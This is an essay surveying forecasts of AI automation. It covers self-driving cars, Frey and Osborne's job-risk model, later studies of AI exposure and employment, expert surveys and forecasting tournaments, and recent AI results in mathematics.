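The columnist John Naughton describes the early road tests in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*. Google's founders chose ten hundred-mile routes around San Francisco, and a trip counted only if the person at the wheel never touched the brakes. The engineers took a year and a half to complete all ten. The cars went on to drive more than half a million miles without causing an accident, about twice as far as an average American drives between crashes. This was limited evidence that they drove better than people, because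 an average driver would have about one chance in seven of doing the same (e⁻² ≈ 0.14), and the Google car had a person ready to take over. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, thought the car could drive only about 50,000 motorway miles by itself without a major mistake.

Carmakers were less cautious. In 2013 Nissan promised to have self-driving cars ready for sale by 2020, and in April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. In November 2020, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) still wrote about cars that could cover wide areas without a driver as a future possibility that "would revolutionize" transport.

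A month earlier, however, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. In early 2026 it reported about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own calculation, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The distance is still too short for a useful comparison of deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death.

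In his 2014 paper, Autor wrote that engineers can get round tacit knowledge by simplifying the surroundings or by having the machine learn from examples. Driverless taxis use both methods. Neural networks learn to recognise cyclists and predict what other drivers will do, while detailed maps, made in advance, show where the kerbs and traffic lights are. Engineers built these taxis without ever discovering Levy and Murnane's complete set of rules. But a service that depends on maps has to expand one area at a time, which partly explains why success in Phoenix didn't quickly lead to a car that could drive anywhere.

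### How 70 labels became 47% of jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, concluded from Google's car that the old boundary between routine and nonroutine work no longer held. They thought that with enough data, computers could do almost any task that didn't require perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They called these three abilities "engineering bottlenecks".

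They used O*NET, an American government database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Then they took nine O*NET ratings for each occupation:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces, for perception and manipulation
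- originality and knowledge of fine arts, for creative intelligence
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others, for social intelligence

A statistical model estimated from the 70 labels how they varied with the nine ratings, then gave each of 702 occupations a score, f. Occupations with similar ratings got similar scores. The formula 1/(1 + e^−f) turned each score into a probability, so a score of 0 became 50% and 0.85 became 70%. An occupation unlike any of the labelled ones got a probability near 50%.

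Frey and Osborne classed occupations with more than a 70% chance of automation as high risk. Those occupations employed 47% of American workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19% worked in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% in safer ones. Frey and Osborne called the high-risk jobs "potentially automatable", perhaps within a decade or two. They didn't forecast how many people would lose their jobs or how many new jobs would appear, although the 47% became famous as a forecast of job losses.

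To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest. Given one occupation labelled 1 (automatable) and another labelled 0 (not automatable), it gave the first a higher score 89% of the time. This showed that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but the labels could still have been wrong, because nobody could yet check which occupations computers would master. The 47% estimate therefore depends on what a small group of experts believed in 2013.

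The estimate also assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same work. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Many people in occupations that had been rated high-risk spent part of their time advising customers or working with colleagues.

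### The three bottlenecks since 2013

Frey and Osborne were mostly right about perception and manipulation. They doubted that engineers would fully solve these problems within a decade or two, and identified cluttered homes, irregular objects and recovery from mistakes such as dropping something as especially hard. Neural networks matched people at naming objects within two years of their prediction, but household robots still struggle with the other problems.

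But their model didn't reflect this difficulty well. It gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation, and a sketch in the paper showed dishwashers as much easier to automate than public relations specialists. One reason may be that the model used skill ratings from O*NET, which are based on how demanding a skill is for people. O*NET's scale for manual dexterity puts screwing in a light bulb at a low level, packing oranges quickly at a medium one and open-heart surgery at a high one. For a robot, packing oranges on a fixed production line may be easier than screwing in a light bulb in a strange house, where it first has to find the lamp.

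Frey and Osborne were wrong about creative intelligence. They thought it unlikely that computers would take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades", and their model gave graphic designers an 8% chance of automation and writers 4%. They knew that programs could already produce endless new drawings and music, but they thought the obstacle was stating human creative values clearly enough to put them in a program. In 2022, nine years later, the public got programs that turned a sentence into a picture, and then ChatGPT. These had learned from huge numbers of human pictures and texts, and from people's ratings of their output, so nobody had to define a good picture. Frey and Osborne missed this possibility even though they had argued that data could replace written rules almost everywhere else.

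People will go on disagreeing about whether computers can make a great painting, but most paid writing and design is held to a lower standard, closer to that of a competent brochure illustration. Economists got the order wrong when they ranked cooks as far more likely to be automated than writers.

Economists were only partly right that work requiring social intelligence was safe. Frey and Osborne pointed out that chatbots kept failing to pass for human in an annual contest, even when conversation was reduced to typed text. Language models have since overcome that problem, and they can also persuade people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. But much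 of the work of caring for others is physical, such as lifting, washing and feeding people, and a language model alone can't do it.

Frey and Osborne got some predictions right too. They expected computers to take over legal writing soon, although Autor and colleagues had listed it as nonroutine. They also foresaw that large collections of code would let programs learn to write other programs from a description. But in the same sentence as the legal writing prediction, they predicted that truck driving would soon be automated and persuasion would not.

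### Office work after 2022

Once language models could write, economists began to rank occupations by how much of the work these models could help with. The best-known ranking is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They called a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged which tasks in the O*NET job descriptions were exposed. The paper estimated that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

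This nearly reversed the earlier ranking. Frey and Osborne had found the greatest risk in low-paid jobs that required little education, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure generally rose with pay. Writers and public relations specialists were among the most exposed, and dishwashers had no exposed tasks. The two studies measured different things, since the first covered all computer-controlled machines and the second only language models. Exposure also doesn't mean replacement, because a lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may draft more of them. Still, the newer ranking better describes where AI first became useful.

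It also undermined Levy and Murnane's expectation that people's work would keep shifting towards expert thinking and complex communication. Explaining and drafting were among the first things people used ChatGPT for. Autor had already become less confident. Months before ChatGPT's release, he published *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), with a subtitle that starts at "Unbridled Enthusiasm" and ends at "Vast Uncertainty".

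### What is worth automating

Even when a machine can do a task, using it may cost more than it saves. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) gives the example of a small bakery where five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did all the checking would save $14,400 a year in wages, less than it would cost to build and run. The paper estimates that, across the American economy, only 23% of the wages paid for such visual tasks went to work that businesses would find worth automating at the prices of the time.

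The number of truck drivers in the United States has grown despite forecasts that automation threatened their jobs. Frey and Osborne gave truck driving a 79% chance of automation, and a 2016 White House report estimated that self-driving technology would threaten or substantially change 1.3 to 1.7 million trucking jobs. The country had about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2012 and about 2.2 million in 2023, according to government figures.

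The sociologist Karen Levy (2021), in *RoboTruckers*, points out that truckers do much more than drive. They inspect the truck twice a day, secure the load, keep food cold, make repairs, deal with paperwork and sometimes unload. Laws written for human drivers and public fear of crashes also slow the adoption of self-driving trucks. In one early demonstration, a self-driving truck took 50,000 cans of beer 120 miles across Colorado with a safety driver on board and an escort of four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

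Driverless taxis came to city streets more than four years before driverless trucks came to motorways, although Karen Levy had also repeated the common view that the technology suited trucks best because motorways have fewer pedestrians and surprises. The company Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston only in spring 2025, and soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. A loaded truck at motorway speed needs a long distance to stop, whereas a taxi can usually pull over when its software can't handle a situation.

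Some work may stay with people because somebody has to answer for the result. Xiang Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives the example of an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old whose family disagrees about how aggressive it should be. The scans and reports are all on a screen, but more data won't settle what the family wants, and a doctor must take legal responsibility for the decision. Li argues that larger models won't change this. Even if a doctor must still approve every plan, a hospital might need fewer doctors if AI prepares the plans and one doctor can review twice as many.

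### What has happened to jobs

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied a large online marketplace for freelancers. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers who offered writing and similar services got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. These losses were small, but they came within months, in work that Frey and Osborne had considered among the safest.

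For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish employees, including journalists, teachers and programmers, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and matched their answers to official records. Many used chatbots, but two years after ChatGPT's release the average effect on their pay and hours was no larger than 1%.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. Cutbacks at technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic could explain part of the drop, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firms.

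*Labor market impacts of AI* (Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, Anthropic, 2026) found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, and only tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs. The Danish and American results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Young people who never get a first job in an occupation may take other work or go back to college, and so never appear in its unemployment figures.

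## How well have surveys of experts predicted which tasks machines would master first?

Frey and Osborne based their 47% estimate on labels from a small group of machine-learning researchers. Other forecasters have asked hundreds or thousands of experts when machines would master particular tasks. An expert who predicts dates for several tasks also ranks them, so the answers can be wrong about the order as well as the dates.

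In recent surveys, experts were fairly accurate in ranking how soon machines would master games, writing and programming, but very inaccurate about mathematics and physical work. In 2023, AI researchers expected robots to be able to wire a house ten years before machines could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Three years later, a mathematician and an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while robots still could not wire a house.

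### RAND's panels of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an experiment at RAND that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately rather than debating face to face. The method was meant to stop people from following the majority or defending an opinion just because they had stated it in public.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of those worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels on different subjects each got four questionnaires about two months apart. In a typical panel, members first proposed developments they expected, then estimated the chance of each one happening in successive periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert gave the development an even chance. They told the panel where most members agreed,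 asked dissenters for their reasons, and passed the reasons on in the next round. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

The panel on automation dated 25 developments, which the report lists from earliest to latest. The table shows seven of them.

| Place in the panel's order | Development | What happened |
|---|---|---|
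| 3 | Direct links from shops to banks to check credit | Spread in the 1970s and 1980s |
| 9 | Automated looking up of legal information | The Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| 10 | Automatic translation with correct grammar | 2010s at the earliest |
| 11 | Automated rapid transit | London's Victoria line ran its trains automatically from 1968 |
| 16 | Widespread robots for housework and refuse collection | Not by 2026 |
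| 21 | Automated highways and car autopilots | Driverless taxis in some cities from 2020 |
| 22 | Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | Possible through the web in the 1990s |

The panel was right to put shop-to-bank links and legal searches early. Its worst mistakes in ordering were to expect translation and household robots before home-printed newspapers. A separate panel on scientific breakthroughs was even more hopeful about translation, placing automatic translators fourth out of 31 developments. That was ahead of reliable weather forecasts and so no later than about 1975, roughly forty years too early.

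The automation panel also expected household robots to arrive before a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. Language models now do well on printed questions like those in IQ tests, but robots still can't do housework.

Some of the other predictions are hard to score. One was that automating office work would displace 25% of the then-current workforce, but Gordon and Helmer didn't explain how to count people who would have changed jobs anyway. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) also used the Delphi method, to study possible applications of AI and their effects.

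### Go, and three surveys of AI researchers

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol nineteen years later, in March 2016.

Two months later, Katja Grace and colleagues began asking AI researchers about 32 tasks. Since a machine had already won at Go, they asked about a harder version, in which the program could practise on only as many games as the best human players. Grace's team estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo about a hundred million. The researchers surveyed thought a machine would have an even chance of managing this within 17.6 years, or by about 2034.

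*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 (21%) replied. Each task went to a random group of at least 24 respondents. Some gave the years by which they thought a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The forecast for each task is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

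They repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 replies, and again in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 version, which covered authors from six publications and conferences and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Around 250 people estimated when each of its 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, do it within a year.

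In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the first two surveys in 2023 with the help of judges. The table updates a selection of tasks to December 2026. The 2022 forecasts are the medians he gives, and the two forecasts marked with an asterisk come from the 2023 survey.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 or 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
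| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | Robots could fold clothes by 2024, but slowly |
| Translate about as well as a fluent person with no training in translation | 2024 | 2027 | About 2024 |
| Write simple Python programs from a description and examples | 2025 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | About 2023 |
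| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 2034 | 2032 | No known demonstration |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | 2032 | Unclear |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 2060 | 2037 | Partly, in 2026 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | Not asked | 2040* | Not by 2026 |
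| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050* | 2026, with some human guidance |

The Putnam is an annual contest for American and Canadian students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student got 90.

Six of these tasks (poker, laundry, translation, Python, the essay and the Putnam) allow a rough score of the 2016 ranking. The researchers put nine of the 15 pairs in the right order, hardly better than chance. Four of the six mistakes came from expecting laundry before translation, Python, the essay and the Putnam. Without laundry, they got eight of ten pairs right. They correctly put the Putnam last of the remaining five, although their date for it was 25 years too late. Six tasks are a small sample, and a different judge might move the date for translation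 by a year or two, but laundry would still be the main source of error.

### Always a few years away

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 experts. Of the 12 milestones he could judge by 2023, they had been too early on six and too late on six. He was especially struck that they had predicted that machines would write high-school essays in 2023, exactly the right year. He got that date from the median answer, while averaging everyone's curves gives 2026.

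The 2022 experts did much worse. They expected machines to play poker at World Series level by 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019. They may have been confused about why the survey would ask about something already achieved, but they did no better on tasks that were still open. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges thought it met five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The experts expected machines to master Angry Birds first, but machines still had not done so. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the experts expected machines to master the tasks and which tasks machines had mastered.

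His explanation is that people name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. A problem that seems moderately hard is "about six years away" in both 2016 and 2022. If it's solved in 2023, the 2016 forecast turns out to be much more accurate than the 2022 one. Experts with settled views and no new information would have given the same dates in both surveys. Experts who always named the same number of years would have given dates six years later in the second survey, but the median date was three years later.

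Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 report. They found that for 15 of 18 tasks, the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 survey. Dates started moving earlier only after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average change across all 32 was one year earlier.

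### Forecasting tournaments

AI researchers may be bad at forecasting, and skilled forecasters might do better. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They predicted the best scores that machines would reach on four tests by June 2022.

The forecasters underestimated progress most on mathematics, where the program of 2021 was weakest. The best program then scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted a score of 13%, but the actual score was 50%. They were also too low on MMLU, a set of examination questions from many subjects, predicting 57% when the best model got 68%. They were slightly too high on recognising pictures altered to fool the program, predicting 70% when the actual score was 67%. Their fourth forecast, for recognising actions in videos, was about right.

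The next year, a larger tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances they assigned to four results that machines later achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
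|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, with six problems that require full written proofs. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold-medal score. Both groups of forecasters had thought this very unlikely. Their forecasts were further off for the olympiad than for any other task they were asked about, and it was also the task that required the most mathematics.

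Four results are weak evidence, especially because all four came from advances in the same kind of program. But the forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 settled questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

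Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts were more accurate than a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but their advantage on the AI questions was about 70% as large as on all questions.

Being surprised by fast progress seems to have made some forecasters bolder. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models had improved faster than most experts expected in 2022 and 2023. By 2025, some forecasters were expecting too much progress on at least one test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The best score had been 72%, and some forecasters predicted about 90% because they reasoned that scores usually climb quickly once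 they get that high. The best score at the end of the year was near 80%.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Simon and Newell expected a machine to prove an important theorem by 1967. By 2023, experts were more cautious. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when an AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". The researchers estimated 27 years, the longest estimate for any of the 39 tasks.

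Machines began solving problems of this kind less than three years later. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a square with sides of one unit make four such pairs, but the four corners of two equilateral triangles of the same side length, joined along a side, make five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved this and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

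By July mathematicians had a counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about undoing maps made from polynomials. For example, you can undo the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) with another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map when its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's slopes, is a constant other than zero. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the example is extremely quick to verify but that anyone searching by brute force would have been unlikely to find it.

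The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is about the zeta function, which starts out as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. He conjectured that, apart from well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points whose real part is ½.

The positions of these points determine how accurately a standard formula estimates the number of primes. If the hypothesis holds, the estimate for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than √x × ln x ÷ 8π, once x is above a few thousand. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the estimate would be wrong by at most 18 billion, or less than one part in a hundred million.

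Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that it was found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results by computer, along with a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

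Strictly, this doesn't meet the survey's description, because Alpöge was involved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Someone who insists on no human input could consider the question unsettled, but it would be odd to still expect the forecast of 2050 to prove accurate.

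This success was one of several. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The ranking measures how well known a problem is more than how hard it is. Djbinder also checked whether AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, as with the Jacobian conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

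The researchers surveyed in 2023 got the order wrong as well as the date. They predicted that machines would be able to wire a house in 17 years, research and write a good machine-learning paper in 19, routinely prove publishable theorems in 22, and solve a Millennium Prize problem in 27. This roughly matches the order of how many people can do each task, from most to fewest.

### Too early for robots, too late for mathematics

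Experts have mostly expected machines to master physical work earlier than they did. RAND's panel expected household robots before car autopilots, and researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to do laundry by about 2022. Driving may be an exception. The 2016 researchers thought machines would be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, and Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, though only on a few routes, which is far short of doing the whole job.

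Experts' errors about language have changed direction. In the 1960s they expected translation decades too early. Their 2016 forecasts for translation, essays and simple programs were about right or a few years late, and in 2022 they thought machines were years away from tasks that ChatGPT managed within months. Their recent forecasts in mathematics were about 25 years too late for both the Putnam and the famous open problem. Forecasts about games show no consistent bias. Hut's forecast for Go was about eighty years too late, the 2016 survey was right about poker, and its forecast for Angry Birds was too early.

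Part of this pattern comes from when we check the forecasts. If an expert predicts that machines will master a task in 2050, the only error we could have found by 2026 is that they mastered it sooner. A forecast of 2030 that is too early can't be shown wrong until 2030. This makes experts look more pessimistic about distant tasks than they may be. It doesn't explain why they got the order wrong, though, because once machines solve the open problem before wiring the house, we know which came first.

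### Wording, replies and finished tasks

Small changes to a question can move the answer by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two questions should be nearly equivalent, but the answers were 2047 and 2116. On the task question alone, researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

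The RAND panel's median date for drugs that change personality also moved, from 2050 to 2000 to 1983, as Gordon and Helmer reworded the question, although some members of the panel changed between rounds. People disagree widely even when the wording is the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper about a similar survey in 2019, lists nine answers to a question about translation. The dates respondents gave for an even chance of success range from one to 200 years away.

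If the way a question is asked doubles the predicted wait for every task, the dates will be wrong but the ranking won't change. Differences in how the tasks are defined are more of a problem because they can change the ranking. The laundry question required the speed of a shop employee, while the essay question set no time limit. A robot that folds shirts very well but at a quarter of that speed would fail, so some of the gap between laundry and essays comes from how strictly the survey defined each task.

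Most people who receive these surveys don't answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers first tested whether payment brought in more replies and then offered everyone $50, but about 85% of the people they reached still didn't reply. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average, which could matter because companies build the strongest systems and their staff see them first. However, Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked made little difference to people's forecasts. The main exception was where people had studied. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it to take 74.

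The respondents are also all AI researchers, and they seem to think their own profession is unusually safe from automation. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years, surgeons in 31 to 46 and AI researchers in 80 to 124, depending on where the respondents had studied. In 2023, when asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics. It is too early to judge those answers, but the year's results in mathematics don't support them.

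People can also disagree about whether a machine has done a task. Alexander's judges accepted Pluribus for the poker question, though it never entered the World Series. They didn't accept any program for the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten two professionals by early 2019, but the question required a program to beat the best players using the screen image, and AlphaStar got information directly from the game.

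The prediction about Angry Birds is hard to judge for a different reason. The 2023 survey asked what a leading laboratory *could* do within a year if it tried, and laboratories have little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so the experts may have been right that it was feasible.

The bestseller question may never have a clear answer. Its criterion is a story "good enough" to reach the New York Times list, but books also get there because their authors are famous or their publishers advertise them. A publisher might also prefer not to mention that a machine had written a successful novel.

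## Is there a rule that tells which tasks machines will master next?

Moravec's paradox originally compared only tests and board games with sight and movement, but people often quote it as a general rule that tasks easy for people are always hard for machines. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 ranked tasks roughly by how many people can do them, so they expected machines to wire a house before solving a famous open problem in mathematics. If the general rule held, they could have made a better forecast by reversing their ranking.

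### The tasks nobody talks about

Arvind Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has tested the general version. A test would need a sample of all the tasks there are, with one rating of how hard each is for people and another of how hard it is for machines. He sorts tasks into four groups:

- easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses
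- hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts
- easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football
- hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web

Researchers rarely discuss the first two groups. Programmers routinely solve thousands of the easy problems, and the hard ones show so little progress that serious researchers mostly avoid them. Researchers focus on the other two groups. Football is a good test for a robot because people can already play it, and web search is so useful that companies spend heavily on improving it.

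An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each group. When each rating splits the tasks evenly into easy and hard, the correlation is the share of tasks on which the two ratings agree minus the share on which they differ. Here they agree on 50 and differ on 50, so the correlation is zero. Now suppose researchers ignore 20 of the 25 tasks that are easy for both and 20 of the 25 that are hard for both. The ratings agree on 10 of the remaining 60 tasks and differ on 50, so the correlation becomes (10 − 50)/60, or about −0.67. Anyone looking only at those 60 would conclude that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, even though the difficulty of the tasks hasn't changed.

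Tasks also move between groups. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox, but Narayanan notes that people stopped citing it after the 2012 breakthrough. Recognising a cat is now easy for both people and machines, so it has moved into the group that people rarely discuss. If people drop each example once a machine masters it, the remaining examples will always seem to support the paradox.

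The argument doesn't show that the true correlation is zero. Nobody knows how many tasks belong in each group, or even how to count them, since driving could be one task or a thousand. The few experiments that rated difficulty for both people and machines found positive or negative correlations depending on which tasks they included. Moravec's narrower observation still holds, because robots did lag decades behind chess programs, whichever other tasks are counted. But the argument does remove the main reason for using the paradox to predict what machines will master next, so knowing only that a task is easy for people is little help in judging when a machine will do it.

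### Seven tasks for comparing the rules

Researchers have proposed several other rules. The table applies four of them to seven tasks from earlier in this history. The entries are rough judgements made with the outcomes already known.

| Task | When machines managed it | Under a second of thought? | Do the best people far exceed the median? | Time it takes a person | Cheap to practise and check? |
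|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding long numbers | 1940s | No | Yes | Half a minute | Yes |
| Championship chess | 1997 | No | Yes | Hours | Yes |
| Naming objects in photographs | About 2015 | Yes | No | Under a second | Yes, once people have labelled examples |
| Driving a taxi | 2020, in a few places | Mostly | No | 20 minutes | No |
| Writing competent prose | 2020 to 2022 | No | Yes | An hour | No |
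| Research mathematics | 2026 | No | Yes | Months or years | Yes, if a computer can check the proof |
| Folding laundry at a shop employee's speed | Not by 2026 | Not a mental task | No | A minute per shirt | No |

Seven tasks make 21 pairs. Machines mastered driving and writing prose too close together to say which came first, which leaves 20 pairs for testing a rule.

### One second of thought

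The simplest rule comes from Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, an article for managers from Harvard Business School Publishing (2016), he wrote that AI could probably take over, now or soon, any mental task that most people can do with "less than one second of thought". His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He repeated the rule a few months later (Fortune, 2017).

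Ng was referring to programs that learn from labelled examples, and he warned that they need a lot of data. A photo tagger, for example, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. His rule may have worked because people can label that many examples only if each judgement is quick. Someone who takes a second per example can label nearly 30,000 in an eight-hour day, while someone who takes an hour can label eight.

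The rule fits naming objects well. It fits driving less well, because a driver must make one quick judgement after another with few mistakes. A 20-minute trip lasts 1,200 seconds. If a program made one judgement a second and got 99.9% of them right, it would complete only about 30% of its trips without a mistake (0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30).

The rule ranks only three of seven pairs correctly when applied to all the mental tasks in the table, but the four misses all involve sums or chess, which machines had mastered long before Ng wrote. The bigger problem is that Ng said nothing about tasks that take longer than a second. A manager who took one second as the limit would have been unprepared for programs that write reports and software.

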